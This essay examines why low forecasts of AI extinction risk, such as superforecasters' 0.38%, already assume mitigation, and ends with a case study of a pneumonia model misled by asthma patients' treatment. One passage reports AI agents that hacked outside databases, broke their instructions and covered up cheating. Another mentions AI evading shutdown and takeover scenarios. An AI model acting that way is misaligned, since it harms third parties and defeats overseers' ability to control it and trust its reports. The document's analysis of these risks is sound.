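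The difficulty of killing people in remote places such as the Sahara can help explain why superforecasters thought catastrophe was 5.6 times as likely as extinction, but not why they put catastrophe at only 2.13% when AI experts put it at 12%. An AI could kill a tenth of humanity without reaching those places, though one team argued that killing even that many people would be logistically hard.

Something else must be keeping the estimates low, such as expected regulation and safety work, doubts about an AI's motives, or general suspicion of dramatic forecasts. The write-ups show that expected regulation and safety work lowered the estimates of at least some people, but it would be a mistake to attribute most of the low figure to them. The Institute later did ask for estimates with and without safeguards, in a study of biological risk.

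The 0.38% may be too rough for fine analysis. Several participants complained afterwards about low-effort answers, and one remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050. The same participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that many forecasters had anchored on Ord's 10% estimate, which was mentioned in the question materials, and hadn't wanted to sound more alarmed than Ord. If so, some of them started from a number that already included the response Ord expected.

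### What the sceptics expected in 2023

In April and May 2023 the Institute ran a follow-up with 22 people to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and similar people, chosen because they were concerned about AI. Over eight weeks the two groups read, argued and held video calls, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours.

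The two groups stayed far apart. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

The Forecasting Research Institute listed four main sources of the disagreement, and one was how well each side expected society to respond to the dangers. A sceptic with the alias James wrote that AI experts "understate the likely extent of guardrails". The groups discussed what they would think if an independent evaluator found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. James thought such a finding would probably lead people to do more work on alignment and guardrails. The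 median sceptic also saw about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of coordinated human decisions, high costs or some other reason. The median in the concerned group was 4%.

The sceptics' conditional forecasts show that they would see more risk if this expectation failed. When asked to suppose that AI had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic raised their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe to 1.3%, 13 times the starting figure. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that sceptics mostly expected AI not to do such harm by 2030, and expected society to react well to early signs of it. Two such events would suggest that they had been wrong about both. The median sceptic put the chance of two such events by 2030 at about 0.2%.

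The study comes closest to comparing the risk with and without mitigation in a question about whether governments would adopt certain AI regulations by 2030.

| Group | Chance of the regulation | Risk with it | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 50% | 0.10% | 0.14% |
| Concerned | 36% | 18% | 28% |

In both groups the risk with regulation is roughly a third lower, although the concerned group's figures are about 200 times as high. Rosenberg and colleagues warn against reading the sceptics' difference of 0.04 percentage points as what they thought regulation was worth, because most participants treated the condition as evidence about the world. Governments might regulate because AI had turned out to be alarming, so regulated worlds could look more dangerous for reasons other than the regulation. The participants also gave only the figure with regulation, and the researchers calculated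 the figure without it from that. A world with no such regulation by 2030 still has another 70 years in which to respond, so 0.14% should not be read as an estimate of the risk if people did nothing.

Some results do support the view that the sceptics' estimates depend little on safety work. The researchers asked both groups to imagine that by 2030 most experts who had studied the alignment problem carefully agreed on a theoretical solution. The concerned group's median estimate was 2% with the solution and about 24% without it, while the sceptics' median was 0.10% in both cases. A rule requiring developers to test AI systems before deploying them made no difference to either group.

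The sceptics' medians are consistent with two explanations for their indifference. They may have thought AI unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe even if alignment went badly, in which case their estimates would still hold if safety work were cut. Or they may have expected someone to solve the practical problem eventually, so a theoretical solution by 2030 gave them no reason to change their estimates. Those who listed the likely success of alignment research among their best arguments presumably held something like the second view.

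The concerned group's estimates depended more clearly on mitigation. Six of the eleven members lowered their numbers during the project, and three of those cited the reaction of policymakers and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because people had begun to take the subject seriously and a slowdown in AI research seemed more likely. Another went from 21% to 18% after realising that they had largely left regulation out of their original model. In Ord's terms, these were causal reductions. If regulators relaxed because the group's estimate had fallen from 25% to 20%, they would undo part of what caused the fall.

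### How people misread the 0.12%

In an online discussion, one writer presented 0.12% as the average risk that superforecasters assign to AI doom after months of argument with safety advocates. A participant in the study objected that people routinely misinterpret the figure, because the question was about literal extinction, whereas many people use "doom" for any future in which humanity loses control. The participant said that several of the "sceptics" thought AI could well be the most important issue there is but didn't expect it to kill everyone. The participant put doom at 20% to 30% and literal extinction below 5%, and guessed that the sceptics would have given higher numbers by the time of the discussion.

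The objection is right on its main point, but slightly inaccurate because the question also covered an unrecoverable collapse. An AI takeover that was permanent but left two million people alive, with a large enough economy, would not have counted. Under most definitions, including the one used here, this would be an existential catastrophe if it destroyed humanity's long-term potential.

The 0.38% figure is the median estimate of eleven people, two of whom weren't superforecasters. The Institute picked all eleven because they had given low estimates, so the figure isn't an average for superforecasters in general. The group's mean estimate was 0.46%.

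The sceptics also didn't generally think that their estimates justified doing less. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them wrote. Another called the overall risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". They were much more worried about outcomes short of extinction. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance that, within the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life very much worse, not far from the concerned group's 40%.

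### Their later record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI.

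Some of the forecasts were far off. The median superforecaster expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run by 2024 to cost $35 million, while experts expected $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly cost about $60 million to train.

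These errors weaken one of the main reasons for low estimates that had nothing to do with mitigation, the belief that advanced AI was a long way off. A forecaster who gave up that belief but kept the 0.38% estimate would have to rely more on the remaining reasons, including the expectation that people will respond well. The errors don't show that 0.38% was too low, because a forecaster can be wrong about mathematics competitions and still be right about extinction. The equal scores also give no reason to prefer the experts' 3%.

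The 38 questions can't show whether that expectation was too hopeful, but an earlier contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind suggests it may have been. One team reported in 2022 that forecasters in that contest had underestimated AI progress on most of the benchmarks and overestimated it only on the one related to safety.

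## Low estimates used as arguments against AI precautions

The clearest form of the error would be to cite a low forecast, such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, as a reason for governments to regulate AI less or for funders to spend less on making it safe. Clear examples are hard to find. Opponents of precautions who think the danger is small usually have their own reasons for thinking so. Others point to earlier alarms that proved false, or refuse to put a probability on AI catastrophe.

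The estimates that made news in September 2026 were high. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that people outside the AI companies increasingly took such figures as a safety alarm. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then proposed pacing AI development. President Trump rejected the idea, objecting that the United States might lose its lead over China, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't*. Someone could make that objection at almost any estimate of the risk.

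Critics of the error are easier to find than people who commit it. The political commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looked at how widely experts' estimates differ and concluded that the field can't agree on anything. A reader replied that some of the optimistic forecasts surely allow for governments banning or curbing the technology, and warned against this inference:

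1. Forecasters think an AI catastrophe is unlikely.
2. It would therefore still be unlikely if governments did less to prevent it.
3. Governments can therefore safely do less.

Step 2 requires an estimate of the risk if mitigation were cut, which an all-things-considered forecast doesn't provide. Most published arguments are better than this one.

### LeCun on human agency

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that LeCun called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous". In October 2023, LeCun wrote on X that the risk was considerably smaller than most other potential causes of human extinction, "because we have agency in this". *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?*, an online collection of public statements,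 includes that remark and one from January 2024, in which he compared regulating AI for fear of superhuman intelligence to regulating near-supersonic transatlantic flights in 1925.

Together the remarks suggest this argument:

1. People decide how to build AI, and they will build it so that it stays under their control.
2. AI is therefore less likely to wipe out humanity than most other things that could.
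3. Governments therefore don't need to regulate AI for fear of extinction.

LeCun made the remarks months apart, and his comparison with aviation suggests that he mainly thought regulation premature, so he might not accept this version of the argument. Step 3 requires an estimate of the risk without regulation. In a bracketed note to the October quotation, the collection's editor says that LeCun was estimating AI risk "without strong regulation". If the note is right, LeCun gave the required estimate, though only by comparing AI with other dangers. He may be too confident in engineers, but his estimate would not depend on regulators, so his argument against regulation would not be circular.

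But his remark would be a bad reason to cut safety research, because he expects engineers to solve the problem. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate that included LeCun, describes him as seeing no existential risk "because we will solve it". His opponents wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. The commentary compares LeCun to an outside observer who notes that fires rarely spread through cities, and his opponents to the fire chief.

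The commentator sees a deeper disagreement about engineering. LeCun thinks he knows roughly how to build a human-level AI that remains subservient, while the commentator thinks LeCun's design would produce one that callously pursues its own interests. If the commentator is right, human agency helps much less, because people can't choose a safe design if nobody has one.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has said that he thinks the underlying risk from AI is pretty high but has faith that humanity will rise to meet it. Quoting only his optimism would leave out both the high risk and the response he expects to remove it.

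### Arguments that AI is harmless whatever anyone does

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen offered a simpler argument in June 2023, in remarks from the same collection:

1. AI isn't alive, so it has no wants or goals.
2. It will therefore never want to kill people, with or without precautions.
3. Governments therefore don't need rules to stop it from doing so.

Andreessen gave no probability, and he also had other grounds for concluding that there should be no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. But an argument like his does address the risk if mitigation were cut, because its premise, that AI is not alive, doesn't depend on how much anyone spends on safety.

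Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) is sceptical that AI is about to act on motives of its own, but points out that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous. It discusses an incident in summer 2026 in which AI agents hacked into outside databases, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also violated their instructions and covered up cheating.

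Prakash Narayanan, a former banker who co-hosts a programme about AI, goes further than Andreessen. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* (2026), a debate published by Shapira, he put the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He reasoned that no single AI can take control of the future, because AI is a game with many players and somebody has to pay for every data centre. If he is right, the risk stays at zero without any safety research, provided that competition continues. His estimate depends partly on how he defines doom, since he also gave a 5% chance that people will have discarded every human body for silicon by 2050. Even he doesn't conclude that AI companies should go as fast as they can.

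### Hanania's 12% and 4%

Hanania made a more careful argument in an earlier essay. Hanania, in *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, listed eight reasons why AI might not destroy humanity. He gave each a probability between 10% and 35%, and said that he had made the probabilities up. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If even one of the eight reasons is correct, AI won't destroy humanity.
2. There is an 88% chance that at least one of them is correct, which leaves a 12% risk.
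3. Even if the danger is real, there is a 40% chance that nothing can be done about it, and a 40% chance that politics would prevent a solution. That leaves about a 4% chance that AI is an existential risk and people can do something about it.
4. Frightening politicians could delay an enormously beneficial technology indefinitely, as he thinks happened with nuclear power.
5. People should therefore look for technical fixes but not lobby for government control of the industry.

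The 12% estimate depends only partly on safety work. One of his eight reasons, which he thought 30% likely, is that alignment will turn out to be fairly trivial, but someone would still have to apply the fix. If nobody did, and the other seven reasons were unaffected, his method would give a risk of about 17%. Most of his reasons, such as diminishing returns to intelligence or a permanent stall in research, would hold even with no safety researchers.

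The 4% is closer to the number we need for deciding on precautions, because it is roughly the most that all precautions together could reduce the risk. Hanania thought it high enough that people should work on the problem, so his argument against government control is about its drawbacks, and he doesn't use the low number to dismiss safety work. But one of his discounts, for the chance that political action fails, depends partly on his readers. If they decide against political action because it will probably fail, they make failure more likely. Without that discount, the 4% would be about 7%.

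Another reader noticed a bigger weakness in the arithmetic. Hanania multiplied the probabilities as if the eight reasons were independent, though he admitted that some overlap. If they overlapped as much as the numbers allow, the chance that at least one is correct would be only 35%, the highest of the eight probabilities, and the risk would be 65%. The same made-up probabilities are also compatible with a risk of zero, if the reasons overlap as little as possible.

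His appeal to costs doesn't depend on that calculation. A rule can be a bad idea even when the danger is large, because it might do little about the danger or cost more than it is worth. In the 2023 follow-up study, for example, a rule requiring tests before deployment did not change either group's estimate. Someone can argue against such a rule without a low estimate by showing that r, the risk at a given level of mitigation, is about the same with the rule as without it.

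### Past alarms and the absence of catastrophe

Some sceptics rely on history instead of a forecast. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the predictions of people who expect AI doom have nearly all been wrong. GZERO Media recalls that scribes attacked early printing presses and that newspapers warned about radio. As a case against precautions, the argument would be:

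1. Earlier warnings about AI and other technologies didn't come true.
2. Present warnings about AI are therefore probably wrong too.
3. Precautions against an AI catastrophe are therefore unnecessary.

Neither Marcus nor GZERO Media draws the third conclusion. Marcus called for an international agency for AI in 2023. GZERO Media doubts that AI will end civilisation but thinks its dangers should prompt regulation. It cites Anthropic's disclosures that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that military researchers had tried to make bioweapons with it.

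Anyone who concludes that precautions are unnecessary because AI has not yet caused a catastrophe would have to rule out the preparedness paradox, in which precautions seem unnecessary because they worked. AI companies have been testing and restricting their systems all along. Even if those precautions contributed little, the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about much more capable future systems. A false alarm is more informative when the feared technology arrived without precautions and did no harm, as might be true of radio.

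### Low estimates combined with support for regulation

Other people with low estimates want more precautions. Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, said in 2023 that extinction was probably quite unlikely and that she was more concerned about discrimination. Her view is a reason to write different rules, but not necessarily fewer.

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI governance, holds a less common combination of views. In a debate that Shapira published as *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* (2026), he was relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence causing extinction but supported taxes, regulation and a pause in AI development. His main fear is that a handful of companies will gain enormous power and leave the public enfeebled. He also wants to halt one kind of mitigation, research on aligning superintelligent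 systems with their creators' goals, presumably because he worries about those creators. No one could infer these positions from his low probability of extinction alone.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the estimates themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of such figures. They republished the essay in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction in which they call the latest estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. Their argument is roughly this:

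1. A government should not limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to justify any probability it acts on.
2. Forecasters can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, a reliable theory or their own record on comparable questions.
3. Forecasters of extinction from AI have none of these.
4. Governments should therefore not use their probabilities to justify restricting AI.

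Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, but they can extrapolate from thousands of smaller ones and use physics to estimate the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable basis for estimating the risk from AI. Forecasters have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as precedents, but neither helps much in predicting whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine.

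A forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence that their estimates of rare events are accurate, because exaggerating those estimates barely changes their score. In one thought experiment, forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%, so G would report 1% for a one-in-a-million risk. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, and by very little. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure of F scoring better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses squared error.

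Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, on the same assumptions. That is far more than anyone is likely to answer, so the objection still holds.

Some forecasters acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. Karger, who led the tournament, told 80,000 Hours that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, but according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* he described such numbers as "just gut feelings".

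Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are overestimates, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They also come close to citing the tournament against precautions. They say that if readers trust any of the estimates, it should be the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', and that even 0.38% may be a vast overestimate. (The later finding that the two groups were about equally accurate on short-range questions weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters.) But their conclusion doesn't depend on 0.38% being correct, since they don't think governments should rely on that estimate either.

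If Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using risk forecasts in policy is right, an opponent can't use 0.38% to justify repealing a safety law, just as an activist can't use Hinton's 20% to justify a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor develop only the case against high estimates. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that the people calling for restrictions rely on high estimates and should carry the burden of proof.

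That is a reasonable position on new restrictions, such as a ban on releasing powerful models for anyone to download. It is less convincing for publicly funded safety research, which doesn't restrict what AI companies may do. It also doesn't show that cutting existing precautions would be safe. If an estimate of 10% is unreliable, the true risk could be 0.1% or 40%, and discarding the estimate doesn't lower the risk.

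A reader of the 2024 essay made a similar complaint. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, and the reader asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to argue for this in a later essay, but it is a claim about how the risk changes with policy, and it needs as much justification as the claims they reject. They recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. The reader agreed, but wanted policies that would also do good if the risk were high.

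Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about expected value applies to low estimates too. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by eight billion people gives about 30 million expected deaths, which could justify very expensive precautions. They think it would be unwise to base drastic policy on a number supported by so little evidence. People who call 0.38% obviously negligible also have to reject the multiplication, or explain why precautions would remove almost none of the risk.

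Another reader pointed out that if asteroid risk were near zero only because people would deflect asteroids, the low risk would be no reason not to deflect them. The reader thought this problem made probabilities entirely useless for AI, because companies make their systems controllable as a normal part of building a good product and nobody can say what "no mitigation" would mean.

A government deciding whether to close a safety institute needs only to compare the world with the institute to the world without it. It doesn't have to imagine AI with no mitigation at all, which is hard to do. The comparison may be very uncertain, but it is clear what is being compared.

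### An estimate that rose from 3.38% to 17.42%

These figures can be unstable. In 2025 a blogger published a 3.38% probability of AI doom, and a little over a year later he raised it to 17.42%, about five times as high. He explained both calculations, so readers can check whether he had come to expect weaker mitigation.

| Step in the calculation | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| His own model of the arguments | 37.5% | 42.22% |
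| Past predictions of doom were wrong | Multiply by 0.75 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters give low estimates | Multiply by 0.2 | Average with 0.88%, giving it 60% of the weight |
| Developers and officials seem unworried | Multiply by 0.6 | Dropped |
| Published estimate | 3.38% | 17.42% |

Most of the rise came from the change in method. If he had applied the old adjustments to his new 42.22%, he would have published 3.8%. The new method applied to his old 37.5% gives 15.5%.

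Little of the change came from expecting weaker mitigation, and in one respect he expected more. In 2025 he gave a 20% chance that people would identify a misaligned AI and stop it from taking over. In 2026 he raised this to 30%, because incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems had alarmed both the companies and government officials. This lowered his risk estimate, but other changes outweighed it, including his greater confidence that AGI was coming soon. His very pessimistic view of alignment research's chances did not change.

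His loss of trust in developers and officials is a partial exception. In 2025 he had argued that if people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believed AI would kill their children, they would "pull the plug". Since they hadn't, he took the danger to be small or manageable and lowered his estimate. This treated their behaviour as evidence about the danger, but it also relied on them to act as a safeguard if the danger were real. By 2026 he thought some of them might see the danger and carry on anyway, or be unable to stop because of competition. Dropping the adjustment alone would have raised his estimate from 3.8% to 6.3%.

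The new figure is still an all-things-considered estimate. It includes the 30% chance that people stop a misaligned AI, and it gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters who made their own assumptions about mitigation. He called that weight largely arbitrary and noted that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the log odds with the same weights would have given about 4.9%.

He never offered the 3.38% as a reason to do less. In the 2025 post he wrote that people should lower the odds if they could, and that nobody has to be a doomer to support AI safety. Anyone who used his number to argue for cuts would have been relying on a figure he abandoned within about a year, mostly because he changed his mind about how to combine the evidence.

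## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

Nobody can yet check forecasts of AI catastrophe against outcomes, but medical researchers can check predictions against thousands of hospital outcomes, and they have found the same error. In the mid-1990s, a group in the United States trained computer models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and some of the models predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. The asthma patients in the records had in fact died less often, because doctors had given them more intensive care. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of these predictions would have taken away the care that kept their risk low.

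### The data and the models

Pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States in 1987 and cost over $3 billion to treat. The researchers wanted to identify patients who could safely stay at home. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017), a computer scientist who worked on the project, described a plan to admit high-risk patients to hospital and give low-risk patients antibiotics, with instructions to call if they didn't feel better. Keeping low-risk patients at home could save money, and it may also be safer for them, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

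*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia in 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The researchers had 46 pieces of information about each patient, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. They trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics into a probability), a neural network, and a program that wrote if-then rules.

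The researchers compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each model predicted would survive. Seven of the eight models could each identify a lowest-risk tenth of the test patients, about 435 people, among whom no more than about two died. The error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other.

### How the researchers found the pattern

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the asthma pattern, which Cooper and colleagues didn't mention. One rule the program produced was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. This made no medical sense until the researchers considered how hospitals treated these patients. Doctors usually admitted them straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

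The neural networks had presumably learned the same thing, but nobody could read them to check. They were also the most accurate models. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the gap was only about 0.02.

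The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to remove the asthma error, such as retraining the networks without asthma patients, but they worried about errors they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive treatment, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers the risk, which could lead to these women being sent home. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned that asthma was protective, but the mistake was in a single visible weight that they could change.

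Caruana and colleagues later analyzed data on the same 14,199 patients with a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate risk score for each characteristic and for a few pairs of characteristics. Doctors can inspect each score on a graph. The model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and it also learned the asthma pattern. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain too, which the original team hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but said someone would need to investigate.

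Doctors can repair this model by deleting the asthma score or by changing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the score assumes asthma adds no risk, which is probably still too optimistic. Doctors have to use medical judgment to decide how much to raise it, because the dataset contains no pneumonia patients who stayed at home.

### Why the accuracy tests missed the problem

The prediction was accurate for asthma patients whom doctors kept treating as before, but wrong as a guide to treating them less. Everyone in the dataset was in hospital, so the records gave r(m), the first section's notation for the risk at a given level of precaution, only for hospital care. Even a perfect average of these patients' outcomes put no upper limit on the risk at home.

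Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that using their predictions to decide where to treat people required assuming that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They made this assumption because they had no outpatients to study.

The assumption is probably reasonable for many patients. Healthy young adults seldom die of pneumonia if they get antibiotics, which they can take at home. *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia* (Fine, Auble and colleagues, 1997) also derived its rule from 14,199 inpatients, apparently the same ones. Researchers later tested that rule on real decisions in several countries, and overall it benefited patients.

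But the models could not distinguish patients who would have been at low risk without hospital treatment from those whose risk was low because of it. Cooper and colleagues gave the example of a rule that predicts survival for anyone under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure is above 47.5. Youth is a good reason to expect recovery in or out of hospital. The oxygen threshold is more worrying, because the database counted only readings of about 76 or more as normal. Some patients who satisfied the rule may have survived because the hospital gave them oxygen.

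Testing the models on new patients didn't expose the problem, since those patients had received the same kind of care. The rule-writing program could weight a wrongly predicted survival up to 80 times as heavily as a wrongly predicted death. That made its predictions more cautious in general, but it couldn't correct the asthma rule, because most of the asthma patients it predicted would survive did survive. More records of the same sort wouldn't have helped either, since the neural network's error rate had stopped improving much after about 3,000 patients.

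No one knows how much harm the models would have done. Caruana and colleagues wrote that asthma patients have a much higher risk if they aren't hospitalised, but gave no figure. The researchers had measured the misleading pattern and explained it using what they knew about hospital care. They caught it before any clinical trial of the neural networks, so there are no outcomes for asthma patients sent home on the basis of such a model's predictions.

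### Risk under current care and risk without treatment

Clinical statisticians now treat the two risks as different quantities. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that many published risk calculators don't make clear which of the two they predict, and described four ways for a model to handle treatment that starts after the prediction.

| How the model handles later treatment | What it predicts | Example |
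|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | The event, whether or not the patient gets treatment | A heart attack or stroke, when some patients will start taking statins |
| Counts it as a bad outcome | The event or the treatment | Cardiovascular death, a heart attack or a procedure to restore blood flow |
| Stops counting when it starts | The event before any treatment | Death while waiting for a liver transplant |
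| Imagines that it never happens | The event without treatment | Natural pregnancy without IVF |

The pneumonia models belong in the first row, as do all-things-considered estimates of AI risk. *From algorithms to action* (2024) says such a model assumes that "we will keep making the same treatment decisions as we always did". Only the fourth kind of prediction estimates what would happen to a patient who never gets the treatment. If doctors use any of the other kinds to decide whom to treat, they change the conditions under which the prediction was accurate.

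This can easily happen with QRISK3, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Its developers studied people who weren't taking statins at the start, but ignored whether they began taking them later. If statins work, the predicted risk is therefore lower than the risk for someone who never takes them. A doctor who mistakes it for the untreated risk may decide that a patient doesn't need statins.

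Risk under current care is still the right number to give a patient who will receive the usual treatment and wants to know what to expect. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, argued that it is overstated to call prediction models futile or harmful because they don't estimate the effects of treatment, since such models are meant to predict outcomes and not to establish what would change them. That is a fair defence of the models, but it doesn't support using one to justify withdrawing treatment.

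### What an estimate of untreated risk requires

Hospital records rarely show directly how dangerous an illness is without treatment, because doctors decide whom to treat partly by how ill the patients are. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the patients with a disease are severe cases and half are mild. Among severe cases, 30% die at home and 8% in hospital. Among mild cases, 2% die at home and 1% in hospital. If doctors admit every severe case and send every mild case home, their records will show that 8% of hospital patients died, compared with 2% of home patients. Hospital will look more dangerous than home, although it lowers the risk for both groups. Sending all the patients home would raise the overall death rate from 5% to 16%.

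Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions that must hold for a statistician to avoid such mistakes. *Exchangeability* means that the records include enough of the factors that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the example, the statistician must know which cases were severe. *Positivity* means that patients of every relevant kind had some chance of going untreated. The invented records fail this condition because no severe case stayed at home, so even a statistician who knew the severity of every case couldn't work out the 30%. The pneumonia dataset failed it completely. *Consistency* means that a patient's untreated risk would be the same in a world without the treatment as in the real world. It could fail if, for example, people ate more carefully because they knew no drug was available.

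Clinical trials can supply some of the information missing from the records. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) discusses a method that uses trial estimates to correct for patients who start treatment after the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 9% risk of a heart attack, half of these patients later start a drug, and a trial has found that the drug cuts the risk by a fifth. If the patients who start the drug are otherwise like the rest, the 9% is an average of the untreated risk and four-fifths of that risk, so the untreated risk is 10%.

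Cooper and colleagues wrote that the ideal trial, which would assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random, would be unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home. They planned to study another dataset that included outpatients. They also suggested giving the model to some doctors at random and checking whether their patients did at least as well as other doctors' patients.

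### Models that stay accurate while harming patients

Many hospitals would instead put a model into use and monitor its accuracy. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this monitoring can miss harm to patients, because a model's AUC can stay the same or even rise while the model harms them.

Their main example is a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and stops treating people with a poor prognosis. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worse prognosis, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the people radiotherapy was helping. The table adds invented survival rates to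 their example and assumes equal numbers of patients with each kind of tumour.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survival, slow-growing tumours | Survival, fast-growing tumours | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, because the patients it rated likely to die no longer receive a treatment that worked. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes another danger, using a hypothetical model that excludes some patients from an advanced form of life support. If the treatment later improves enough to help them, nobody will notice, because none of them receive it.

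Another common check is whether the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 40% of the patients with a predicted survival of 40% do survive. This check would reveal a change in the radiotherapy example, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive under the new policy. But a helpful model would lose its calibration too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved anyone's treatment. Either doctors treated each group as before, or their changes didn't affect the outcome.

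These proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with two groups of patients, one treatment and an earlier policy of treating either everyone or no one. On the same assumptions, the pneumonia model's AUC would have fallen as asthma patients with low predicted risks went home and died more often. A self-undermining forecast of AI risk would also lose accuracy, but if the result were human extinction, nobody would be left to correct it.

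### Why AI forecasters can't copy the method

Statisticians can sometimes estimate the risk to untreated patients because doctors treat similar patients differently. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophe, and forecasters have no similar past events to go on either, as Narayanan and Kapoor objected. Forecasters can still estimate what the risk would be if mitigation were cut, but they can't check the estimate in a trial.

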